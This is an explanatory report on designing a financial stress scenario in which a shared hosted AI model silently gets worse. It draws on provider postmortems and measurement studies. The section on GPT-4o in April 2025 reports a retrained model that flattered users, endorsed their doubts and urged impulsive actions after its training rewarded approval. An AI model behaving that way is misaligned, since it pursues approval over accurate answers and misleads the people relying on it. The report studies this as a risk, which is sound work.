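# Silent degradation of a shared AI model as a stress scenario

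## What the scenario is, and why an outage test does not cover it

Silent degradation is a loss of output quality in an AI model while the service that delivers it stays available and reports no errors. It matters most for hosted models, which run on a provider's or cloud company's servers and which customers reach over the internet. Many organisations can use the same hosted model, so one fault can make decisions worse at all of them in the same week. A stress scenario is an invented account of something going wrong, with specific dates and sizes, which organisations work through to find out how they would cope.

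### How one model comes to sit behind many organisations

Most banks that want a language model to read loan applications rent one rather than train their own. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of the financial firms surveyed ran internal workflows on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products are built on. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. These shares total far more than 100%, so many firms use more than one supplier, but they mostly choose from the same few companies.

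British figures point the same way. The Bank of England runs the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most material to their business, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they buy, compared with 77% for the AI they build, and 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor. "Third-party" covers much more than hosted language models, so the share of important systems that run on one shared model, which is the figure a scenario builder would want, would be smaller than 53%.

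A deployer is an organisation that uses a hosted model in its own products or decisions. Its software sends each request to an endpoint, meaning an address and a model name, and gets text back. The same model can have several endpoints. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists slightly different names for one Claude model depending on whether customers buy it from Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock or through Google Cloud. Two lenders can therefore depend on the same model without having any recorded supplier in common.

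The model name also settles how much can change without the deployer's consent. Version pinning means requesting a dated model version that the provider undertakes not to replace. For older Claude models, a name ending in a date refers to one fixed snapshot, while the shorter name without the date is an alias that points to the most recent snapshot. A deployer using the alias can get a different model one morning without having touched anything. (Since its 4.6 generation Anthropic has left the date out of the names, but it makes the same promise about them.)

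Anthropic promises not to change a pinned model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its configuration. The request router, the safety classifiers and the code that picks each next word fragment can still change, and Anthropic warns that such updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". The retirement of a pinned version is harder to miss, because OpenAI emails affected customers in advance and the model accepts no more requests through the standard interface after the shutdown date.

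### What an availability monitor measures

Deployers monitor their hosted models. Google Cloud's ready-made dashboard for this shows query rates, throughput, latency and errors, and most monitoring of this kind amounts to tracking uptime, error rate and response time. The service contracts define these terms exactly.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests return a server error code for at least five minutes. Google promises 99.5% monthly uptime for most models, which allows 216 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Customers who reserve capacity on certain models also get a speed target, measured in word fragments per second. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) defines availability as the percentage of requests that do not return a 500 error code.

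Suppose a lender's model mistakes annual turnover for monthly income on an application and returns "approve" in the right format after two seconds. The server marks the response as a success. The request counts towards uptime, adds nothing to the error rate and meets the speed target. Amazon's formula gives this approval the same weight as a correct one. If a change made the model faster, these measurements could improve even if its decisions got worse.

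The cloud companies can't fairly be faulted for this, because they can check whether a server sent a reply but not whether the applicant will repay. Only the deployer can find that out, by having staff re-examine the file or by waiting to see who defaults.

### What existing exercises rehearse

A stress scenario is a hypothetical event, usually "severe but plausible", used to find weak spots before a real event exposes them. It is not a forecast. Some exercises test firms one by one, while others test a whole system. The Bank of England's current system-wide exercise, on private markets, examines how a severe global downturn would affect funds, investors and banks together, and what would happen to the flow of credit. AI is among the options for the next system-wide exercise, though the Bank has made no decision, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's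 Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

The Bank's firm commitments concern cyber attack. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a 2027 operational resilience test that will include advanced AI as a source of sophisticated cyber incidents and the service disruption that follows. The trade body UK Finance likewise says the AI scenarios under consideration involve simultaneous disruption at many firms with little time to respond. An intruder can stay hidden for months, but firms notice disruption when it happens, and a firm that rehearses for it practises moving work to a backup supplier or to staff once an alarm has gone off. Silent degradation sets off no alarm, so a firm could pass the test with full marks and still never use its plan when the model degrades.

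### Four conditions

The scenario needs all of the following:

1. The service stays up: requests get answers, on time and without error codes.
2. Quality falls: a larger share of the answers is wrong than before.
3. The loss reaches many deployers in the same period.
4. No one tells them.

If the service stops working, the scenario is an outage, for which most large firms already have a plan. If the service stays up and quality holds, only the model's behaviour has changed. It may word its answers differently or decline a slightly different set of borderline applicants, with no more mistakes in total. Deployers may find that annoying, and may mistake it for something worse, but it hardly justifies an exercise.

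If the loss affects only one deployer, it is an ordinary model-risk problem. The cause is probably the firm's own prompt or data feed, the firm can compare its results with its competitors', and a customer it wrongly turns away can try a lender whose model still works.

Once the provider announces the dates and the affected models, the event resembles a product recall, because deployers can stop using the model, switch to another, and re-examine a known batch of decisions. The remaining harm is whatever built up before the announcement. Anyone writing the scenario also has to decide what "no one tells them" means, because it covers both a provider that hasn't noticed the fault and one that has noticed and is still investigating. If the provider is already investigating, a phone call might end the hidden period, but if the provider is unaware, the evidence has to come from the deployers.

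### Two routes to the same loss

A model-side change is any change by the provider that alters the model's outputs. It can be in the weights, the serving stack or the product layer. The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the model, including routing, compilers, numerical precision and the choice of each next token (a word or part of one). The product layer is what the provider wraps around the model, such as system prompts, default settings and the handling of conversation history. Anthropic's Claude models have lost quality through such changes while continuing to answer.

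The other route is input shift, in which the model stays the same but the world changes, so new cases differ from those the model was built on. COVID-19 caused input shift for many models in 2020.

A model-side change and an input shift can look identical from inside a lender, since in both cases more decisions turn out wrong. A model-side change affects only the deployers whose requests pass through the changed part, and it may spare those who buy the same model from another cloud. Input shift can affect firms regardless of supplier, including those that built their models in-house. The provider can look up when it made a model-side change and reverse it. No one can reverse a recession that shifts the inputs, and version pinning does not help because the model has not changed. Input shift can also be silent even when its cause is widely reported, if no one has yet measured its effect on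 the accuracy of loan decisions.

### How it differs from an outage

A real outage makes the contrast easier to see. At 04:37 Pacific time on 27 February 2026, error rates rose for customers using Google's Gemini models through its Vertex AI service. They stayed high for 1 hour and 58 minutes. According to Google's incident report, which Pingoru's *Google incident* (2026) reproduces, the cause was a configuration change to a safety filter that supports all Gemini models. (Even if every one of those minutes qualified as downtime, the outage would fit within the monthly allowance in Google's current terms.)

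An outage starts at a specific minute, which any customer can find in the logs. Silent degradation can start just as abruptly and from a similar cause. If the change to the filter had distorted answers instead of producing errors, the incident might have had no visible start. Degradation caused by input shift may not start at any single moment.

Software usually detects an outage before people do. In March 2025 an automatic alarm at GitLab, a company that hosts tools for programmers, reported too many errors in its AI service. GitLab's *AI Gateway* (2025) traces them to "too many requests" refusals from Google's model service, which GitLab's software passed on to customers as server errors. GitLab had recently tightened the alarm's threshold and rated the incident as medium severity, so the alarm was catching fairly small problems. A deployer that wants a comparable alarm for wrong answers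 has to build it and pay people to establish what the right answers were.

Recovering from an outage mostly means getting requests to succeed again and having staff clear the queue. Recovering from silent degradation also requires a look-back review, in which the deployer re-examines decisions made while the model was degraded. This review is harder than restoring the model because the logs don't show which decisions were bad.

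During an outage, applications wait. This can hurt people who need money that day, but the lender can still make the right decision the next day. During silent degradation, the lender keeps paying out loans and sending refusals, and the harm from wrong decisions builds up. A lender that falls back on a crude scoring rule during an outage will also make bad decisions, but it will at least know which ones to revisit.

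### The AI Consortium's version of the distinction

The Bank of England and the FCA jointly run an Artificial Intelligence Consortium, in which people from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities discuss AI risks with the regulators. According to the Bank of England's minutes, members raised the possibility in October 2025 that widespread use of the same or similar models could lead to correlated errors. The minutes for February 2026 record members discussing that firms can see little of performance changes and update schedules, and that vendors often introduce updates at short notice. Members saw this as a possible source of correlated risk.

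The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop at the June 2026 meeting on contagion, the spread of trouble from firm to firm, which compared two kinds of event. The fast, visible kind could unfold within minutes of an outage at a provider. In the slower kind, correlated errors build up gradually across firms and "may only become apparent through cross-firm comparison". Members concluded that effective testing could require several firms to take part together. They advised against forecasting specific outcomes and preferred wargaming, in which participants play through a simulated event. Another workshop proposed four steps for handling failures: identify the type, detect it through observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis, and apply controls chosen in advance. Silent degradation is hard to handle this way because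 the signals a firm observes by default do not reveal it.

According to the minutes, these views are the members' own, do not represent the Bank, the FCA or the members' employers, and should not be read as a sign of future policy. The minutes summarise a discussion and offer no measurements or worked cases, so they are better evidence that practitioners take the problem seriously than that it is likely or large. "Contagion" is a slightly misleading word here because the lenders all draw on one source, or face the same change in the world, rather than infecting one another. Barriers between firms would therefore do little good, but sharing what each firm observes might help a lot.

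### Twelve invented lenders

The calculations that follow use one invented example. Twelve lenders each use the same hosted model to decide 2,000 loan applications a day. Staff at each lender re-examine a checked sample of 30 decisions a day, or 1.5%, to measure accuracy. A decision counts as correct if a careful underwriter with the whole file would have made it, so errors include both bad loans granted and good applicants refused. One day the share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 92%, while the service stays up and nobody announces anything.

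| Invented example, per day | One lender | All twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| Decisions re-checked by staff | 30 | 360 |
| Wrong decisions at 95% correct | 100 | 1,200 |
| Wrong decisions at 92% correct | 160 | 1,920 |
| Additional wrong decisions | 60 | 720 |

If applications arrived evenly around the clock, a two-hour outage of the model would delay 2,000 decisions across the twelve lenders, and every lender would know within minutes. Silent degradation would pass that number on the third day, with 2,160 additional wrong decisions already on their way to the applicants.

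## Choosing the cause: how a hosted model gets worse while it keeps answering

The cause determines which of the twelve lenders lose accuracy, whether version pinning protects them and who can fix the problem, so a scenario author has to choose it before setting dates or sizes. Anthropic and OpenAI have described several real cases in enough detail that the author has little need to invent one.

When a lender uses a hosted model to review a loan application, its software sends the file with a question. If the lender uses a product that wraps the model, the product adds standing instructions (the system prompt), a setting for how long the model should reason, and earlier parts of the conversation. A router passes all this to one of many servers. The server uses the model's weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next, code called the sampler picks one, and the cycle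 repeats until the answer is complete. The server returns an error code if a step crashes, times out or refuses the request, but not if a step runs normally on bad numbers.

| Layer | How quality falls | Why no error appears | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining rewards the wrong behaviour | The server does the same arithmetic with different numbers | Deployers on a pinned version |
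| Serving stack | Requests reach badly configured servers, or the sampler loses the best token | Each step still produces a valid token | Deployers whose requests run on other hardware or another cloud |
| Product layer | The model reasons for less time, loses its history or has to be brief | The model works normally on worse instructions | Deployers who send their own prompts and settings straight to the model |

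Since Anthropic can still change the router and the sampler under a pinned version, pinning guards against new weights and not much else.

### New weights: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI regularly retrains the models behind ChatGPT, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how one update went wrong. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with some other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated GPT-4o flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's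 *Tech Brief* explains this behaviour, usually called sycophancy, as pursuing people's approval rather than improving the answers.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff could clearly see that the model was behaving badly. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

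Before launch, the new version scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy that could have backed them up, and it released the update. It did not announce the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle. At the time, 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

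This was a bias more than a loss of accuracy, and it would show up differently in a lender's figures. Suppose that the 60 additional wrong decisions a day in the invented example are all bad loans that the model approves because the applicants' covering letters sound confident. The approval rate then rises by three percentage points, which a manager can see on an ordinary dashboard without re-checking any files. If the errors are instead 30 bad approvals and 30 bad refusals, the approval rate doesn't change.

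A bias can also leave accuracy unchanged. A lender that makes 2,000 decisions a day at 95% accuracy gets 100 wrong, perhaps 50 in each direction. If the model becomes more agreeable and the errors shift to 90 bad approvals and 10 bad refusals, staff who re-check a sample will still measure 95% accuracy, while the number of bad loans nearly doubles. An author who chooses this kind of cause should have the lenders track approvals and refusals separately, because a check of overall accuracy would miss the change.

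GPT-4o's users noticed the problem within days because they were reading its flattering replies. A lender whose software keeps only the word "approve" or "decline" from each reply would have discarded that evidence.

### Wrong servers and stray characters: Anthropic in August 2025

Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 without any retraining. Anthropic runs the models on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three faults in this infrastructure that overlapped in time.

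On 5 August some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version able to take in a million tokens at once. These servers still returned answers, but the answers were worse. Anthropic doesn't explain why a server set up for very long inputs should do badly on short ones. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

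The loss was uneven across users. Routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, its follow-ups probably went there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, while the others saw nothing unusual.

Exposure to misrouting also depended on where the customer bought the model. Anthropic found that misrouting on Amazon Bedrock began on 12 August and peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's Vertex AI, it ran from 27 August to 16 September and affected less than 0.0004% of requests. Engineers deployed the corrected routing on 4 September, but it did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI until 16 September, or Bedrock until 18 September.

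A separate fault corrupted the choice of tokens. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, and a performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. It did not affect customers of Bedrock and Vertex AI. A lender would probably notice this kind of fault, since software that expects "approve" is likely to stop if it receives Thai text instead.

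### How a sampler can lose its best candidate

The remaining fault, a compiler bug, is the most useful to a scenario author because it can produce wrong answers that look normal.

For each position in its answer, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When the temperature setting is zero, the sampler always picks the most probable token. Otherwise, it picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. To avoid picking nonsense tokens, Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99.

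In an invented example, a model reads a loan application and assigns a probability of 0.90 to "approve", 0.08 to "decline", 0.015 to "refer" and 0.005 to all other words combined. With a threshold of 0.99, only the three named words can be sampled, and "approve" comes out about nine times in ten. At temperature zero, it comes out every time.

The software first has to find the most probable tokens, using an operation called top-k that returns the k largest entries in a list. Exact top-k always returns the right entries, while approximate top-k is faster but may miss a few. For example, an approximate method can divide the list into groups and keep only the largest entry from each. A fairly likely token may then be dropped because it shares a group with a more likely one, but the most likely token is always kept because it is the largest in its group. Any mistakes should therefore affect only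 tokens that hardly matter, which is why Anthropic was willing to use an approximate method.

On the TPU servers, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. In the loan example, the sampler then chooses among tokens that share the remaining 0.10 of probability, of which "decline" holds 0.08. An application that the model would nearly always have approved then gets a refusal about four times in five, at normal speed and in the right format.

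An older fault had masked this one. In December 2024 engineers had found that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The cause was rounding. The models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the chips work natively with 32-bit numbers, and the compiler (the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip) converts some steps to 32 bits for speed. If the leading token has a probability of 0.4012, the nearest 16-bit value is about 0.4004. When one step sets a cut-off at the 32-bit value and the next compares the 16-bit value with it, the token falls below the cut-off and is dropped.

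Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August), its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been masking the fault in approximate top-k, which then reached customers.

The fault was hard to catch because it appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). It also came and went depending on what ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could fail once and then work, so a lender that repeated a suspicious request might well have got the right answer the second time and attributed the error to ordinary randomness.

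Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints fitted the pattern. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Bedrock and Vertex AI customers were again unaffected. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

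### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

Users started complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for it to investigate. It opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the misrouting began. The notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported two faults found and fixed on 9 September, added Opus 3 on 12 September, and gave the full explanation on 17 September.

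Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and tried the change on a small group of users. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In a long programming task, it can correct code that fails and still pass the test. A model that gives a lender a one-word decision has no later step in which to recover, so loan decisions could get worse while the provider's benchmark scores held up.

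Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. A lender that sends applicants' bank statements to a model has good reason to want these restrictions, but they mean the provider may be unable to find the lender's bad decisions unless the lender finds some first and shares them.

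Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine load-balancing change.

Anthropic promised better tools for investigating feedback and more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live system. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn points instead to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism is fair, at least for the sampler, because a test could feed it a list of probabilities and check that it keeps the largest, without judging the quality of prose. But this fault appeared only under certain conditions, and the test would have had to reproduce them to catch it.

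### Changes around the model: Claude Code in March and April 2026

The problems in spring 2026 came from the software around the model, not from its weights or servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces weeks of complaints to three changes in Claude Code. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model directly.

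Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March it lowered Opus 4.6's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort. A model at lower effort reasons less before it answers, and nothing in the answer shows this. Anthropic explained the new default in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium. Complaints continued, and on 7 April the company reversed the change, which it now called "the wrong tradeoff".

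On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to save computation. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which reduces the computation needed for the next turn, and deletes the cached copies after a period of inactivity. Engineers wanted to drop the old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, since the cached copy would be gone anyway. Instead, the software dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

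Code reviewers, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released the fix on 10 April. The bug did leave one trace outside the answers, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the cache. Anthropic thinks this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. A deployer could check its bills for the same trace, an unexplained change in tokens per decision, at no cost.

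The last change was to the system prompt. On 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The invented lenders' loss of three percentage points matches this figure only by coincidence, and a result on one of Anthropic's evaluations is not evidence about loan decisions.

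### What users saw, and what the company told them

Users had been gathering their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code first to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

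Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, before Anthropic published its findings. He defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users and disputed the claim that reasoning depth had already fallen by about 67% by late February, arguing that a new display setting kept the reasoning out of saved transcripts without reducing it. The dates partly support him, because the earliest change Anthropic later admitted to came on 4 March, too late to explain a fall in February. But on 9 February Anthropic had started letting the model decide how long to think, so some of the fall may have been real. Laurenzo was right that something had gone wrong, though her files probably made part of the problem look worse than it was.

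In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the effect of a prompt instruction that was live for four days. Neither number is a safe basis for deciding how large the drop in a scenario should be. Repeated measurements of the same endpoint are a better guide.

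Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The company denied that it ever degrades its models on purpose, though it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Some users felt that it had first implied nothing was wrong and then blamed them. A week before the explanation, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) offered another theory, that people had grown used to a tool that once felt magical and had started to notice its flaws. That was a reasonable guess at the time, and it would be just as reasonable for a lender whose loan officers say that the model "feels worse". But Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

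A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that people who work with the model interactively notice a drop in quality and can correct course, but that errors in an automated pipeline go unnoticed until several tasks later. This difference matters a good deal for lenders. Nearly all the complaints that exposed these incidents came from interactive users.

### Similar reports from OpenAI

OpenAI has had comparable trouble, though less detail is public. ChatGPT uses an automatic switcher to choose which model answers each question. In August 2025 the switcher went offline for hours, and chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5 seemed "way dumber" as a result (Republic World, *‘GPT-5 Seemed Way Dumber’*, 2025). *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that on 15 May 2026 the head of OpenAI's coding tool Codex acknowledged that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 there over the previous 48 hours. The next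 day he said the problem was fixed. The source is a minor website, so this case deserves less weight than those that companies have written up themselves.

An incident on 27 October 2026 is closer to the scenario because it involved the interfaces that deployers use. OpenAI posted a notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), and listed three parts of its API as affected. The opening notice did not give a cause or specify whether "degraded performance" meant slow answers or bad ones. A lender that read it that morning would have learned that something might be wrong, but not whether to stop making decisions.

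### How much of a lender's work these faults would have reached

None of these incidents is known to have affected every deployer equally. The table applies the shares of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests to a hypothetical lender that makes 2,000 decisions a day, assuming one request per decision.

| Where the lender buys Sonnet 4 | Share misrouted | Decisions affected per day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 5 August | 0.8% | 16 |
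| Anthropic, worst hour on 31 August | 16% | 320, if that hour's rate lasted all day |
| Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | About 4 |
| Google Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Fewer than 1 in 100 days |

If a fault affects a share *s* of requests and lowers accuracy on them by *d* percentage points, the lender's overall accuracy falls by *s* × *d*. With *s* at 16%, the invented three-point fall requires a *d* of nearly 19. Accuracy on the misrouted requests would have to drop from 95% to about 76%, and the rate of the worst hour would have to continue all day. With *s* at 0.8%, a three-point fall is impossible, because overall accuracy would fall by only 0.76 points even if every misrouted decision were wrong.

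The 2026 changes would not have affected a lender that called the API directly, but they might have affected one that had built its loan agent on the Agent SDK, even if it didn't think of itself as a Claude Code customer. The organisers of an exercise could usefully ask firms whether they know which of the two they use.

A scenario author who wants all twelve lenders to lose the same three points therefore has to go beyond the recorded incidents. The fault must affect all requests, or a random share of them, and the lenders must all buy the model through the same route. If some lenders buy through another cloud, leaving them unharmed would be more realistic and would give the participants something to discover when they compare results.

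### Reach and concealment

New weights could have the widest effect, because they alter every answer a model gives on every server. But lenders have good reason to pin a version, and a provider that replaced the weights of a pinned version would be breaking a promise. A fault in the serving stack affects pinned and unpinned customers alike and requires no bad faith from the provider, so it is the cause most likely to reach many careful deployers at once. A change in the product layer does not affect customers who call the API directly.

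The record is less helpful about concealment.

| Fault | Layer | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Weights | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 |
| Misrouted requests | Serving stack | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | Serving stack | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Approximate top-k, Haiku 3.5 | Serving stack | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
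| Approximate top-k, Opus 3 | Serving stack | 25 August 2025 | 12 September | 18 |
| Lower reasoning effort | Product | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning history | Product | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit | Product | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

This list includes only faults that somebody noticed, so it is weak evidence of how long the least noticeable faults last. The longest-lasting one is a poor example of a hidden fault, because Anthropic had told users about the lower effort and kept it for a month despite their complaints. Misrouting is a better example, because it ran at a low level for 24 days before an unrelated change made it conspicuous. Without that change it might have lasted much longer, though it would also have done little harm.

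To do serious harm and stay hidden, a fault needs to spread its errors thinly across all deployers, make them in both directions, and keep the output in the right format. A sampler that sometimes loses the best token fits this well. Suppose each decision is a single word, "approve" or "decline", and losing the best token always produces the other word. If this happens in one request out of 30, it flips about 67 of a lender's 2,000 daily decisions. About 63 right decisions become wrong and about 3 wrong ones become right, which gives the 60 additional errors in the invented example. If the lender normally approves 60% of applicants, its approval rate falls by only about 0.7 percentage points.

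The arithmetic works for a model that answers in one word. If the model first writes several hundred words of reasoning and loses the best token at the same rate, the text will contain odd words that any reader would notice, and the model may or may not recover before it decides. The author can restrict the fault to very short answers, which is plausible because the real fault varied with batch size and configuration, or can have the lenders store only the final word.

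The scenario also has to explain why the provider doesn't catch the fault, since Anthropic now says it tests its live systems continuously. Drawing on the events of 2025, the scenario could have the provider test mostly on long tasks, in which the model recovers from its mistakes, while the privacy terms the lenders insisted on keep its engineers from seeing the incorrect short answers.

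## Setting the size and frequency: what repeated measurement of hosted models shows

Companies write up the faults that somebody noticed, so a scenario author can't use their reports to estimate how often hosted models change or how much a typical change reduces accuracy. Since 2023, several research groups have measured these changes by putting the same questions to the same endpoint on different dates and comparing the answers. Their work gives a usable estimate of how often models change, but much less evidence of how much harm the changes do.

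### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known and most misread measurement is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks, including maths problems, opinion surveys, code writing, a US medical licensing exam and visual puzzles.

In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime or composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so and wrote 638 characters on average, but the June version mostly skipped the reasoning and wrote about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%,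 so most of the fall came from the June version not following the instruction.

In the first draft of the study, GPT-4's accuracy fell much further, from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated those figures. All 500 numbers in that draft's test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, without either doing any arithmetic.

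Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, spotted the problem and tested the models on 500 composite numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they report that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when a model listed the possible divisors, it usually didn't check them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, which routine fine-tuning (further training after the main training) can easily cause, but that the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

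The final version of the study, with composites added, fits this reading. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it got almost every composite right and almost every prime wrong. The March version scored 84.0% overall, so if it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it got about 70% of the composites right. It did much worse on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites because these had no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and many random composites are even or end in 5. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on which numbers the researchers chose.

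The difference between behaviour and capability matters less to a lender. If its prompt stops working, applicants get wrong decisions that day, even if the model could have done better with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point about products built on these models. But a scenario author should not base the size of the degradation on a 33-point fall from a task on which the model was largely guessing.

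The change was not silent either, because OpenAI offered the March and June versions side by side under dated names. A customer who had pinned the March version could keep using it until OpenAI retired it. The study measures what can happen when one release replaces another, but it does not estimate how often a provider alters a release that is supposed to stay fixed.

### Losses on more ordinary tasks

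The medical exam is a better guide to the size of the degradation because it resembles professional work and has known answers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and GPT-3.5's fell by 0.8 points. GPT-4 changed its answers to 12.2% of the questions, and GPT-3.5 changed its answers to 27.9%. Accuracy fell by less than this because the June versions corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

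If the invented lenders' model changed as many answers per point of accuracy lost as GPT-4 did, a three-point loss would come with about 174 changed decisions out of a lender's 2,000 each day. Because the only options are "approve" and "decline", each changed decision would be either newly wrong or newly right. There would be 117 newly wrong and 57 newly right, which gives the 60 additional errors.

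Some large falls in measured performance would stop a lender's software from working rather than cause it to produce wrong results unnoticed. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks despite being told to return only code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, up from 52% in March, so the model's programming had improved. A lender whose software expects a single word would hit the same kind of formatting problem within minutes, so this kind of failure is a poor choice for a scenario about silent degradation.

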